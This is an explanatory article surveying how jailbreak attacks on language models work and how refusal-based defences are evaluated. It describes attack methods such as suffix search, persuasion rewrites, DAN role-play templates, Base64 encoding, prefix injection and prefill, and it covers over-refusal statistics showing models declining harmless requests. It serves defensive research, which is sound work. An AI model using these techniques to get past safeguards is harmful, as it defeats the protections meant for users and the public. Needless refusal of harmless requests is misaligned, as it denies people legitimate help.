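# Testing refusal-based AI defences against one attack and against many

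## What is a refusal-based defence, and how is its robustness measured?

A large language model learns from a vast body of human writing to produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Some of that writing covers how to build weapons, run frauds or break into computers, so after this first stage of training a model will often answer questions on those subjects. Companies that offer models to the public generally want them to decline, so they train the models further, and many add protective instructions or a separate filter. These measures are *refusal-based defences*. In a *jailbreak attack*, a user tries to get round such a defence by rewording, encoding or extending a harmful request until the model answers what it would otherwise refuse.

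*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists 34 attack methods and 20 defences, nearly all from 2023 or later. Anyone testing a defence therefore has to choose which attacks to run, and the same defence can look excellent against one set of attacks and poor against another.

### Training a model to refuse

Developers usually train a model to refuse by imitation. They collect harmful requests, pair each with a polite refusal, and adjust the model's parameters until the refusal becomes the likely continuation. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, write the objective as minimising the average of −log P(r | q), where q is the harmful request, r is the safe response, and P is the probability that the model assigns to r after q. The formula has no term for harm, so the model learns only that a certain sort of text precedes "Sorry, I can't".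 Developers have to test whether it also refuses when the same text is disguised.

Yuan and colleagues also found that, in two chat models of the Llama 3 series, 99.5% of refusals had their refusal words within the first five tokens. The opening words largely determine whether a model refuses, and a model that begins its reply without refusing tends to continue with the harmful answer.

Refusal training must include harmless examples, or the model learns to refuse every request. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a typical training set of 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals, 4,500 ordinary instructions with ordinary answers, and 200 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones (such as asking how to kill a computer process), also with ordinary answers.

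*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares imitation with two alternative training methods on the same base models. In the first, the training examples include a chain of reasoning about whether the request is safe before the answer. The second, preference optimisation, uses a better and a worse reply to each request and trains the model to shift probability towards the better one.

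### Other defences

*Adversarial training* trains the model on requests that carry an attack. The best-known example is R2D2, which *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced along with a benchmark that much later work uses. R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 harmful requests, each with an attacking string attached. In each round, it draws eight of them and improves their strings for five steps against the current model. It then updates the model using three losses. An "away" loss lowers the probability of the compliant opening that the attack aims for, a "toward" loss raises the probability of a fixed refusal sentence, and a third loss, computed on ordinary conversations, keeps the model useful. Training took 16 hours on eight high-end graphics processors and used only one kind of attack.

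A variant that needs less compute perturbs the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, instead of searching for actual words. It then trains the model to refuse despite the perturbation. *MIXAT* (2025) combines the two ideas by rewording the harmful request persuasively and then perturbing the embeddings of the reworded version.

*Protective prompts* are text that the developer puts before the conversation to steer the model towards refusing, without changing the model's parameters. The text can be a plain reminder to behave responsibly, or a string that a computer search has tuned against known attacks, as in RPO (robust prompt optimisation).

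*Filters* sit outside the model. A separate classifier reads the user's message, the model's reply or both, and if it flags them, the system replaces the reply with a stock refusal. To the user, this can look just like a refusal by the model itself. One very simple kind, the perplexity filter, uses a language model to measure how improbable a text is and blocks anything that reads like gibberish.

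Mazeika and colleagues call filters system-level defences and the rest, including protective prompts, model-level defences. Their large comparison covered only model-level defences. They argue that a fixed set of attacks can test these reasonably well, but that a fair test of a filter needs an attack built for that filter.

*Circuit breakers* are a borderline case of refusal-based defence. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) propose them in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* as an alternative to refusal training and adversarial training. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a vector, a long list of numbers, and certain vectors accompany harmful answers. The method trains a modified copy of the model so that its vectors on harmful text point in a direction unrelated to the original ones (the cosine similarity between old and new falls to zero). The training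 also keeps the vectors on harmless text, and on existing refusals, close to where they were. A harmful answer that has already begun then breaks down, sometimes into nonsense, which is not strictly a refusal. Circuit breakers still belong in this discussion because Zou and colleagues tested them with HarmBench's requests and attacks, just as one would test refusal training. On one Llama 3 model, the average share of harmful requests that got through fell from 38.1% to 3.8% across ten test conditions.

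### The families of attack

An *attack family* is a group of attacks that work on the same principle.

GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) is the standard example of *suffix search*. It leaves the harmful request unchanged and appends a string of tokens, usually meaningless to a human. It then swaps tokens in that string to make the model more likely to begin its reply with a phrase of agreement. A default run tries 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, so it takes about 256,000 queries to produce a suffix of about twenty tokens.

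PAIR and TAP use a second language model to write attack prompts. This model disguises the request, receives the target's reply and tries again. TAP organises these attempts as a tree, so it can develop several approaches at once. The resulting prompts are ordinary prose, and producing one takes tens of queries, compared with hundreds of thousands for GCG.

PAP relies on *persuasion*. It also uses a model to rewrite the request, but the model uses a list of 40 persuasive strategies, such as an appeal to authority, and doesn't need replies from the target to do this.

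AutoDAN is a *genetic search*. It starts from human-written jailbreak prompts, recombines and mutates them over many generations, and keeps the variants that come closest to getting the harmful answer.

*Human-written jailbreaks* are the oldest kind. People post templates online, and users paste their requests into them. Many templates give the model a role to play, the most famous being "Do Anything Now" (DAN). Templates are free to use, but easy to block once they are well known. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) found that one popular template got Vicuna, an open model with weak safeguards, to comply with 90% of the test requests, but did not work on GPT-4 for any of them. They suspect that OpenAI had patched GPT-4 against the template.

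*Encodings* rewrite the request in a form that the model can read but that its refusal training may not have covered. Examples are Base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits), ciphers, and languages with little text online, such as Zulu.

*Multi-turn attacks* spread a harmful request over a conversation. Each message seems acceptable given the one before, and the harmful content appears gradually. Crescendo is a well-known example.

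Researchers disagree on how to group attacks into families. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) groups GCG with PAIR and TAP, because all three improve their prompts using feedback, and puts AutoDAN elsewhere. Xu and colleagues group GCG with AutoDAN, because both exploit the model's internal scores, and put PAIR and TAP elsewhere. A defence tested against GCG and PAIR has therefore faced one family under the first grouping and two under the second, so the number of families is hard to interpret without the names of the attacks.

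### What the attacker can see

Attacks also differ in the access they need. With *white-box* access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can guide the search using gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would change the output. With *black-box* access, the attacker can only send inputs and receive outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) splits the black-box case in two, because some systems return a probability for each possible token along with the text, which makes the search much easier.

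GCG and AutoDAN in their usual forms need white-box access. PAIR, TAP, PAP, encodings, human-written templates and multi-turn conversation need only an ordinary chat window. An attacker who lacks the target's parameters can still run a white-box attack on an open model and use the resulting prompts on the target, which researchers call a *transfer attack*. Chao and colleagues did this with GCG suffixes found on Vicuna, and 4% of the requests succeeded on GPT-4. Because those suffixes were made for a different model, the result gives little idea of what GCG could do with access to GPT-4's parameters.

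### Counting successes

A benchmark for these attacks is mainly a list of harmful requests, each called a *behaviour*. HarmBench has 510 behaviours, of which 400 are text only and 110 include an image. JailbreakBench has 100.

A *judge*, which can be a person, a classifier or another language model, then decides whether the attack has worked. Chao and colleagues define the attacker's task as finding a prompt P such that JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True, where LLM(P) is the model's reply and G is the harmful goal. The judge compares the reply with the goal rather than with the prompt because, as Xu and colleagues explain, the disguise may have changed the wording so much that the attacker's goal is no longer clear from the prompt.

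The definition of a successful attack is partly a matter of convention. HarmBench counts an attack as successful if the model clearly tries to carry out the requested behaviour. Buggy malicious code still counts, but a reply that only discusses the subject does not. These rules are sensible if the aim is to measure refusal, because they separate a model's safeguards from its competence, but they also mean that a successful attack may not have produced anything dangerous.

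Early papers used a cruder judge, a program that counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no phrases such as "I am sorry". In Chao and colleagues' comparison, this method agreed with human experts 56% of the time, against 90.7% for a good language-model judge. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that such phrases are an even less reliable sign of refusal in models that reason at length before answering.

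The headline figure is the *attack success rate*, or ASR. In most of the work discussed here it is the share of behaviours for which the attack obtained a reply that the judge called harmful:

ASR = behaviours broken ÷ behaviours tested

Definitions of the attack success rate vary slightly. Mazeika and colleagues define it for a single behaviour, as the share of N attacking prompts that succeed. With one final prompt per behaviour, averaging over the behaviours gives the formula above. Xu and colleagues divide successful attempts by all attempts. The difference matters when an attack gets several tries at each behaviour, because one success in ten tries is a 10% rate when counting attempts but a broken behaviour when counting behaviours.

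For example, *MIXAT* evaluates its defences on 40 behaviours from HarmBench, so each behaviour accounts for 2.5 percentage points of the ASR. One defended model is Llama 3 8B after adversarial training on perturbed embeddings. To measure its ASR under GCG, the tester runs a separate suffix search for each of the 40 requests, sends the model each request with its finished suffix, and passes the replies to the judge. The judge rates three of the 40 replies as harmful, an ASR of 7.5%. Without the defence, the same attack succeeded on 19 of the 40 requests, or 47.5%.

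With 40 behaviours, each one changes the score by 2.5 points, so scores of 5% and 7.5% differ by a single request. Small samples are also noisy. If the 40 behaviours were a random sample of all the harmful requests a model might receive, which they are not quite, three successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to about 20%.

### The cost of refusing too much

A model that refuses every request has an ASR of zero but is useless, so evaluations also measure *over-refusal*, the tendency to decline harmless requests. The usual test is XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that sound alarming. JailbreakBench is stricter and matches each of its harmful behaviours with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, it pairs a request for a plan to run a fake charity with a request to describe businesses that have illegally used charitable donations.

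Adversarial training can make a model refuse harmless requests as well as attacks. In the worked example, it cut GCG's successes against the Llama 3 model from 19 to three, but it also cut the share of harmless XSTest prompts the model answered from 98.0% to 48.4%. Some models refuse many harmless requests even without an added defence. Chao and colleagues found that Llama 2 refused more than 60% of the harmless requests they tested, while Vicuna refused 9%.

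Nguyen and colleagues' results for one model, Gemma 2 9B, show how much a test on a single set of prompts can miss. StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak are collections of harmful prompts. StrongREJECT includes plain requests, role-play and simple encodings, while WildJailbreak has 2,000 adversarial prompts unlike those in the training data.

| How Gemma 2 9B learned to refuse (Nguyen and colleagues) | ASR on StrongREJECT | ASR on WildJailbreak | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
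|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal training | 72.1% | 59.1% | 0.4% |
| Imitation | 31.0% | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| Imitation with reasoning | 7.9% | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| Preference optimisation | 0.0% | 3.4% | 31.6% |

A single number can't rank these models fairly. Training with reasoning scores nearly as well as preference optimisation on StrongREJECT, but barely better than plain imitation on WildJailbreak. Preference optimisation scores best on both, but it refuses almost a third of the harmless prompts, which the model trained with reasoning hardly ever does.

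### Three things "a combination of attacks" can mean

Every attack figure in that table comes from prompts that predate the defence. Critics of such tests often call for "a combination of attacks" instead, but that phrase can refer to procedures that measure quite different things.

Testing a defence against many attacks can mean running each attack separately against every behaviour and counting a behaviour as broken if at least one attack succeeds. The share of behaviours broken is the *union success rate*, which *MIXAT* calls the "At Least One" attack success rate, or ALO-ASR. For example, if one attack breaks behaviours 1, 2 and 3 in a test of 40 behaviours, and another breaks 3 and 4, their separate rates are 7.5% and 5%. Together they break four different behaviours, so the union rate is 10%. The union rate is never lower than the rate of the best single attack, and the less the attacks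 overlap in the behaviours they break, the further it rises above that rate.

It can also mean merging several techniques in a single prompt or conversation, which makes a *composed attack*. Chu and colleagues test one called Combination, which encodes the request in Base64 and adds instructions about how the reply must begin and what style it must follow. Unlike the union, a composed attack isn't guaranteed to succeed at least as often as each of its parts, because the techniques can interfere with each other. Against Vicuna, Combination succeeded on 13% of the requests, slightly less than the 15% for Base64 alone.

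The remaining sense is an *adaptive attack*, one that changes in response to the defence it faces. It can use a single technique, but it comes up in the same discussions because a test with one off-the-shelf attack leaves it out as well. A *static attack* is fixed in advance and reused unchanged. Chao and colleagues ran a static test by replaying GCG suffixes that had broken 80% of behaviours on unprotected Vicuna, this time with a perplexity filter in place. The rate dropped to 3%. But the search that produced those suffixes was not run against the filter, so it was not designed to avoid gibberish. Chao and colleagues state that replayed attacks give only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve.

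An attacker can do better by rerunning the search with the defence switched on, so that each failure guides the next attempt, or by redesigning the attack for that defence. Nasr and colleagues redesigned their attack for several filters meant to catch prompt injection (instructions that an outsider hides in material the model reads). They fed each filter's confidence score back into the search so that it favoured prompts that got past both the filter and the model. The term "adaptive" is not used consistently for the first approach. Rerunning GCG against a defended model is adaptive in the broad sense, because the search responds to feedback from the defence, but Nasr and colleagues don't apply the word to generic attacks that a tester runs on a small computing budget without redesigning them for the defence.

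## Why does holding against one attack say little about the next?

Calling a defence robust means claiming that no attack of some agreed kind will get past it, but a test runs only a handful of those attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack shows that a defence fails, while the defender has to rule out every attack to show that it holds.

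The defender wants to know the union success rate, which is how often at least one of the attacks available to an opponent succeeds. This rate is never lower than the success rate of any single attack, so a test can only give a lower bound on it.

An attack's success rate is a lower bound on the share of behaviours vulnerable to some attack. A rate of 30% means that at least 30% are vulnerable, but a rate of zero only means that the share is at least zero, which is true of any model before testing.

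A pollster can generalise from a sample of voters because the sample is random, but nobody picks attacks at random. An attacker looks for the weakest spot, and the average result over the attacks that a tester happened to run doesn't estimate how well the defence holds there.

Only a proof can fully establish that a defence will hold against untried attacks, and such proofs exist for some image classifiers. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports attacks on a network that reads handwritten digits. The network's makers had proved that it would classify at least 93.32% of the test images correctly if the attacker changed no pixel by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacks reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, within a percentage point of the proven minimum. Such a proof needs a precise limit on what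 the attacker may change, and text has no natural limit of this kind.

Logically, passing one test proves little, but there are more practical reasons why defences that pass one test so regularly fail the next, often badly.

### Fitting a defence to the attack that tests it

Researchers learned much of this from image classifiers. An *adversarial example* is an image altered so slightly that people see no difference, but the classifier gets it wrong. Attackers usually find one with a gradient search. They compute which small change to each pixel would most increase the classifier's error, make that change, and repeat, staying within a fixed limit per pixel. The usual score is *robust accuracy*, the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under attack. Unlike a low ASR, a low robust accuracy is bad for the defender.

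Detectors that flag altered images were a popular defence, and Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten of them, from seven papers, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. One detector read the classifier's inner layers and caught 99% of the adversarial examples that two simple attacks produced. Against a stronger attack that made no attempt to avoid detection, the best version they could train caught 81% and also flagged 28% of ordinary images. When they optimised the attack to evade the detector as well, the defence failed. Against attacks tailored in this way, five of the ten detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

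Another of the ten detectors relied on a statistical difference between natural and altered images of digits. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the border pixels, which are almost always blank in that dataset and which the attack happened to disturb. The difference disappeared in small colour photographs, so the detector had picked up a side effect of one attack on one dataset. The perplexity filter, which catches GCG's gibberish, is open to the same objection.

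Adversarial training can also overfit to the attack used in training. Thermometer encoding is a defence that replaces the brightness of each pixel with a row of ones and zeros. The classifier was trained against an attack designed for the encoded images, and it reached 80% robust accuracy against that same attack. Athalye and colleagues cut this to 30% with a better attack. The combined defence was therefore weaker than adversarial training without the encoding, which reaches about 50%. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the training attack, which they consider too weak to prepare the model for stronger ones.

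RPO, a protective prompt tuned against known attacks, is a similar case among language models. When Nasr and colleagues trained a language model by trial and error to write new attacks against it, they reached an attack success rate of 98% on HarmBench. They conclude that a carefully tuned prompt can block a fixed set of attacks without generalising to others. R2D2 may also fail to generalise, since its adversarial training uses only suffix search.

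### Searches that miss what is there

A defence sometimes holds only because the attack was weak. When an attack finds no input that gets past the defence, no such input may exist, or the search may have been too poor to find one.

Athalye and colleagues identified a common way that defences make attacks search badly, which they call *obfuscated gradients*. A defence can spoil the gradient that guides the search even though the adversarial examples still exist. A calculation that jumps instead of changing smoothly gives a gradient that is zero or wrong. If the defence alters the image at random each time, the gradient also changes each time. Very long chains of computation make the gradient vanish or explode.

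The attacker can work around all of these by substituting a smooth approximation for the jumpy step when computing the gradient, averaging the gradient over many random draws, or restating the problem so that the search avoids the long chain. Athalye and colleagues applied these workarounds to nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attackers. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the workarounds broke six of those completely and one partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and their published figures held up.

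One of the broken defences resized and padded each image at random. The strongest attack its developers tried left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy, and they dismissed optimising over many more random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues optimised over those choices by averaging, and accuracy fell to zero.

Researchers who propose defences also tend to stop their searches for attacks early. The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can make the output jump. The original evaluation ran attacks for 20 to 40 steps and reported 50% robust accuracy for a version with adversarial training. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimated the average slope around each image from 20,000 random perturbations, ran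 the search for 100 steps, and reduced the same network's robust accuracy to 0.16%.

Even an attack built for a particular defence can be a weak test. Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack on one of the ten detectors failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the examples. The attack's objective was badly scaled, so the gradient search could hardly optimise it. A tester who stopped there would have reported a robust defence, but Carlini and Wagner changed the objective and broke the detector.

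Some results should make a tester suspicious. A black-box attack should never do better than a white-box one, because the white-box attacker can do everything the black-box attacker can. Random guessing shouldn't find examples that a gradient search misses, and an attack with no limit on the size of its changes should always succeed. Thermometer encoding failed the first of these checks in its original evaluation, where its accuracy was 80% under white-box attacks but 67% against adversarial examples transferred from a different model. A rough equivalent for language models would be a human-written template that succeeds where GCG, with full access to the parameters, fails. This would be only a hint, because GCG changes only the suffix and could fail for that reason.

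### Thirteen broken defences and AutoAttack

Image researchers responded to these failures by testing more of their defences against adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The team then used existing techniques to break all thirteen of the recent defences they tried, most of which had gone through such a test. The researchers who built these defences had often reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence, without working out what it would take to break their own. No single strategy would have defeated all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that a person has to design the attack for each defence.

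Croce and Hein asked how far a tester could get without any tailoring. Their answer, *AutoAttack*, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD-CE is a gradient search that adjusts its own step size. It tries to increase cross-entropy, the usual measure of a classifier's error.
- APGD-DLR is the same search with a different measure of error, which a defence can't distort simply by rescaling the classifier's outputs.
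- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer.
- Square Attack makes random changes and keeps the ones that help. It needs only the classifier's output scores, so a spoiled gradient doesn't affect it.

AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image and counts the image as broken if any of them succeeds. It found lower robust accuracy than first reported for all but one of 49 models from recent papers. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight.

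The results for individual attacks show why testing against one is not enough. These three networks classify small colour photographs, and the figures are the percentage of images they still classify correctly.

| Defence | Reported by its authors | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 47.0 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
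| k-winners-take-all | 52.4 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |
| An altered training loss | 31.4 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |

A tester who used only APGD-CE would rate the last defence the best by a wide margin, although two of the other attacks break it on every image. FAB finds no adversarial examples against k-winners-take-all, so the 79.3% is the network's accuracy without an attack. Square Attack is the weakest of the four against standard adversarial training and the strongest against k-winners-take-all.

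Croce and Hein give two reasons for using diverse attacks. Any one attack may fail badly on some model, and attacks with similar scores may succeed on different images. The first reason matters far more in their main results. The four attacks together never beat the best single one by more than 2.2 points, so most of the benefit came from not having to guess in advance which attack would be best.

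AutoAttack is still no substitute for an attack tailored to the defence. It left k-winners-take-all with 18.5% accuracy, while Tramèr and colleagues' tailored attack reduced a very similar network's accuracy to almost zero. Croce and Hein, who developed AutoAttack, recommend it as the minimum test for a new defence.

### What changes when the input is text

The same logical asymmetry applies to language models, as do the problems of overfitting and weak searches. Nasr and colleagues argue that the evaluation of language-model defences in 2025 was worse than that of image defences ten years earlier, because most authors reused old attack prompts or ran generic searches on small budgets.

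But the image researchers' remedies don't transfer neatly to language models, for several reasons set out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). A gradient search on an image can approach its goal in small steps because pixels can change by tiny amounts. In text, the search has to swap one word for another, and the gradient poorly predicts the effect of a swap. A failed gradient attack is therefore even weaker evidence that a defence works for a language model than for an image classifier.

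Language-model researchers also have no agreed set of changes that an attacker may make, and they nearly always allow any input. Image researchers settled on a limit on how much each pixel could change, which was artificial but let them compare defences and sometimes prove things about them. For language models, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) divides single-message attacks into eight categories and seventeen mechanisms. It includes at least one mechanism from each category, but not all seventeen, and it leaves out multi-turn attacks. A list like this can show which known attacks a tester has tried, whereas a pixel limit also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

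Success is also harder to define, because a judge has to decide whether a jailbreak worked, while a classifier's answer is either right or wrong. Rando and colleagues note that an attack may fool the judge as well as the model, and so be counted as a failure. A defence that filters replies with a model similar to the judge can get a near-perfect score just because the two agree.

People are better than programs at breaking language-model defences, or were in 2025, and this may be the biggest practical difference from image defences. On images, algorithms that needed little compute broke defences far more effectively than any human could, so a tester could run the best known attack overnight. Nasr and colleagues report that experts using trial and error routinely outperformed automated attacks on language models. Many of the most effective methods, such as role-play and long conversations,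 are hard to express as something a program can optimise. A language-model version of AutoAttack would therefore leave out some of the strongest attacks.

Rando and colleagues also mention the more hopeful view that language models might be easier to defend than image classifiers, because a language model only has to avoid certain behaviour, whatever the context, rather than give the right answer in every case. However, the way developers train models to refuse creates weaknesses that image classifiers don't have.

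### Two gaps in safety training

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two explanations for why safety training fails, which they call competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

*Competing objectives* arise because a chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attack can set these against each other. In a prefix injection, for example, the attacker tells the model to begin its reply with a particular cheerful phrase. The model complies because the instruction is harmless and training has penalised it for refusing harmless instructions. A refusal is then a very unlikely continuation, because people rarely agree enthusiastically and then decline in the next sentence. The choice of phrase matters, since the attack on GPT-4 stopped working when Wei and colleagues replaced the phrase with a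 simple greeting. In a related attack, the attacker forbids the model to use the words that refusals usually contain.

*Mismatched generalisation* arises because a model's general training covers far more than its safety training does. This would explain why encoding a harmful request works as an attack. A large model learns Base64 from the internet, but its safety training probably contained few or no harmful requests in Base64. Splitting words into pieces or asking for unusual output formats can exploit the same gap.

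Fixing one of these weaknesses does little to fix the other. Developers can add encoded requests to the refusal training, which closes part of the gap in coverage but leaves the conflict between following instructions and refusing. They can also train the model to prioritise refusing over following instructions, but this helps only when the model detects that a request is harmful. A defence can therefore do very well against role-play and badly against ciphers even when both tests are sound.

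Wei and colleagues don't expect larger models to solve the problem. The conflict between objectives is part of the training, and a more capable model can read more kinds of disguised request, all of which safety training would have to cover. Wei and colleagues used both ideas to design new attacks, which worked on the leading models of 2023. That supports the explanations, though it doesn't show what happens inside a model. The two categories overlap. An attack that encodes the request in Base64 becomes much stronger when it also asks for the reply in Base64. Wei and colleagues explain this in the same way as prefix injection, saying that the opening of the reply, now in Base64, no longer steers the model towards refusing.

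### Refusal in the first few tokens

The opening of the reply matters so much because that is mostly what refusal training affects. One sign of this is that nearly all the refusals Yuan and colleagues counted showed themselves within five tokens. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi and colleagues (2024) found that safety training of Gemma and Llama 2 models often changes their behaviour mainly in the first few tokens of an answer. After that, the trained model behaves much more like one without safety training, so little remains to stop an answer that has started to comply.

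Several attacks that look unrelated exploit this. GCG searches for a suffix that makes an agreeable opening likely, while in prefix injection the attacker asks the model for one. In a *prefill attack*, the attacker types the opening directly, using a system that lets users write the start of the model's reply. A perplexity filter may stop GCG's suffixes, but the other two attacks can still exploit the same weakness.

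Later work suggests that training can make refusal extend further into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary preference optimisation with a version that trains the model in stages, and measures how strongly each suppresses the tokens of an unsafe answer at each position. Between positions 20 and 100, where the effect of ordinary training has usually faded, staged training suppressed these tokens 2.7 times as strongly on average. The models trained in stages also resisted prefill attacks better, as one would expect if shallow refusal was the problem.

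*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) adds that a model halfway through a harmful answer still has the information it would need to stop. The researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and examined the model's internal state at that point. The sign of harmful content was clear there, and became clearer the longer the answer went on. Ordinary refusal training doesn't make the model use this information so late in an answer.

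Depth in tokens can't be the full explanation, and Qi and colleagues themselves say that safety may have other kinds of depth. If a model fails to recognise a request in cipher as harmful, its answer may not start with a refusal that an attacker would need to get round.

### One shared mechanism or many?

None of this shows whether different jailbreaks do the same thing inside the model. If they do, a developer might stop them all by fixing that one thing.

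Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, argue that they do. They start from the *refusal feature*, a direction in the model's internal vectors that earlier research had linked to refusing. To find it, they give the model 500 harmful and 500 harmless instructions, record the vector h at the last token of each, and subtract one average from the other:

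r = mean of h over harmful instructions − mean of h over harmless instructions

Next, they took prompts from GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a set of human-written jailbreaks that had succeeded against three open models. For each attack, they measured how the average vector moved from the plain requests to the disguised ones. All four attacks moved it in roughly the direction of −r, making the vectors for harmful requests more like those for harmless ones. The similarity to −r was far above chance, but on two of the three models it stayed below 0.6 (1 would mean exactly the same direction) in every layer. Much of the movement was therefore in other directions.

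For stronger evidence, they reran the successful attacks but, at each layer, reset the vector's component along r to its average value for undisguised harmful requests. All four attacks then succeeded far less often. Yu and colleagues conclude that suppressing the refusal feature is a general mechanism behind jailbreaks, and they based a form of adversarial training on that idea.

Earlier research had found that steering the refusal feature controls whether a model refuses, so the intervention, which turns that feature back up, could restore refusals however the attack had worked. The experiment shows that these attacks fail when the feature is at full strength, but it doesn't show that they all weaken it in the same way.

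Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reach the opposite conclusion. They ran 10,800 jailbreak attempts, using 35 attack methods, on five open models. They also trained *probes*, small classifiers that use a model's internal vectors at the end of the prompt to predict whether the attack will succeed. On new prompts from attack methods in the training data, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% for the other two.

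To test whether this knowledge transfers, Kirch and colleagues trained probes on nine of the ten most successful attacks and tested them on the tenth, leaving out a different attack each time. Average accuracy on the omitted attack ranged from 41% to 79% depending on the model and the type of probe, and many individual results were worse than random guessing. The best transfer was on a Ministral model that had no explicit safety training. If every attack succeeded by suppressing the same simple feature, a probe trained on nine of them should have recognised the tenth by that feature. Kirch and colleagues infer that different attacks rely on different features.

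A probe trained on nine attacks could fail on a tenth even if all ten share a feature, because it learns whatever predicts success in its training data, including quirks of those nine. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have missed universal features. Their experiment also differs from that of Yu and colleagues, who looked only at successful attacks and measured what had changed from the plain request, while the probes had to distinguish successful attacks from failed ones.

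If attacks share a single mechanism, protecting the refusal feature should help against every family of attack, including those not yet invented, and a good result against a few attacks would be real evidence about the rest. But if the mechanisms are separate, each new family could need its own repair, and a defence's record against known families would be little evidence of how it will perform against the next one.

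Results from 2026 fit neither view completely. *HARC* (2026) separates a direction for recognising harm from one for refusing. The role-play attack DAN suppressed the refusal direction but left the harm direction active, and PAIR did the reverse. An attack that hides the request in computer code suppressed both. Having two directions may also explain Yu and colleagues' result. Their refusal feature is the difference between harmful and harmless requests, so it probably mixes the two directions, and attacks on either could look like attacks on the same target. *SpecCloak* (2026) likewise cites work in which some jailbreaks suppressed refusal although the model still judged the request to be harmful.

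Other evidence is more limited. In a case study in *NeuroBreak* (2025), an expert used a visual tool to inspect a model and found that several attacks that add a template to the request shared one path to failure, while TAP's rewritten requests took another. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) found a single jailbreak direction that worked across datasets and harmful topics in models that also read images. This shows transfer between topics, which is different from transfer between families of attack. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 attacks on ten models and found extremely uneven success, even on the newer models. Separate mechanisms would produce this unevenness, but so could a single mechanism if some attacks were better at exploiting it.

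Attacks most likely work through a small number of mechanisms, each shared by several attack families, though *HARC* compares only three attacks, which is too few to establish how many mechanisms there are. If this is right, a tester who has already tried DAN will learn more from PAIR than from another role-play template, and a defence that only strengthens refusal will still miss requests that the model no longer recognises as harmful.

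## How many more requests get through when several attacks are tried in turn?

If jailbreaks work through a few different mechanisms, a tester who tries attacks from several families should break more behaviours than one who uses only one family. The union success rate measures how many more. In published tests, the difference is often large enough to make a defence that looked excellent look nearly useless.

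### Calculating the union rate

Let B be the set of behaviours in a test, and let S(a) be the behaviours that attack a breaks. For k attacks, the union success rate is

U = |S(a₁) ∪ S(a₂) ∪ … ∪ S(aₖ)| ÷ |B|

The symbol ∪ merges the sets and the vertical bars count the members, so a behaviour counts once however many attacks break it.

Calculating U requires a record of which behaviours each attack broke. Many papers publish only the ASR of each attack, but those figures still set limits:

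largest single ASR ≤ U ≤ the smaller of 1 and the sum of the ASRs

U equals the highest single ASR if the best attack breaks every behaviour that the others break. It equals the sum of the ASRs if no two attacks break the same behaviour. For two attacks with ASRs of 30% and 20%, U must lie between 30% and 50%.

It also helps to know what U would be if the attacks succeeded independently, so that one attack's failure on a behaviour told us nothing about the next attack's chances:

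U = 1 − (1 − ASR₁) × (1 − ASR₂) × … × (1 − ASRₖ)

Each factor is the share of requests the model still refuses under one attack, and the product is the share it refuses under all of them. In the example, at least one attack succeeds on 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44% of requests. The share tends to be lower with real attacks, because some requests are easier to get answered than others under any disguise.

Papers don't always make clear whether they are reporting a union. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, point out that "ASR" is used for unions over attack variants and for two ways of counting repeated tries of one attack. The share of behaviours broken by at least one try of the same attack also rises with every extra try, but it is not a union in the sense used here.

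A union also accumulates the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of refusals as harmful, and its errors are independent, thirty attacks that all failed completely would still produce a union rate of about 26%. The effect is much smaller with six or seven attacks, but measuring a low union rate over a long list of attacks requires an accurate judge.

### Defences trained against one attack

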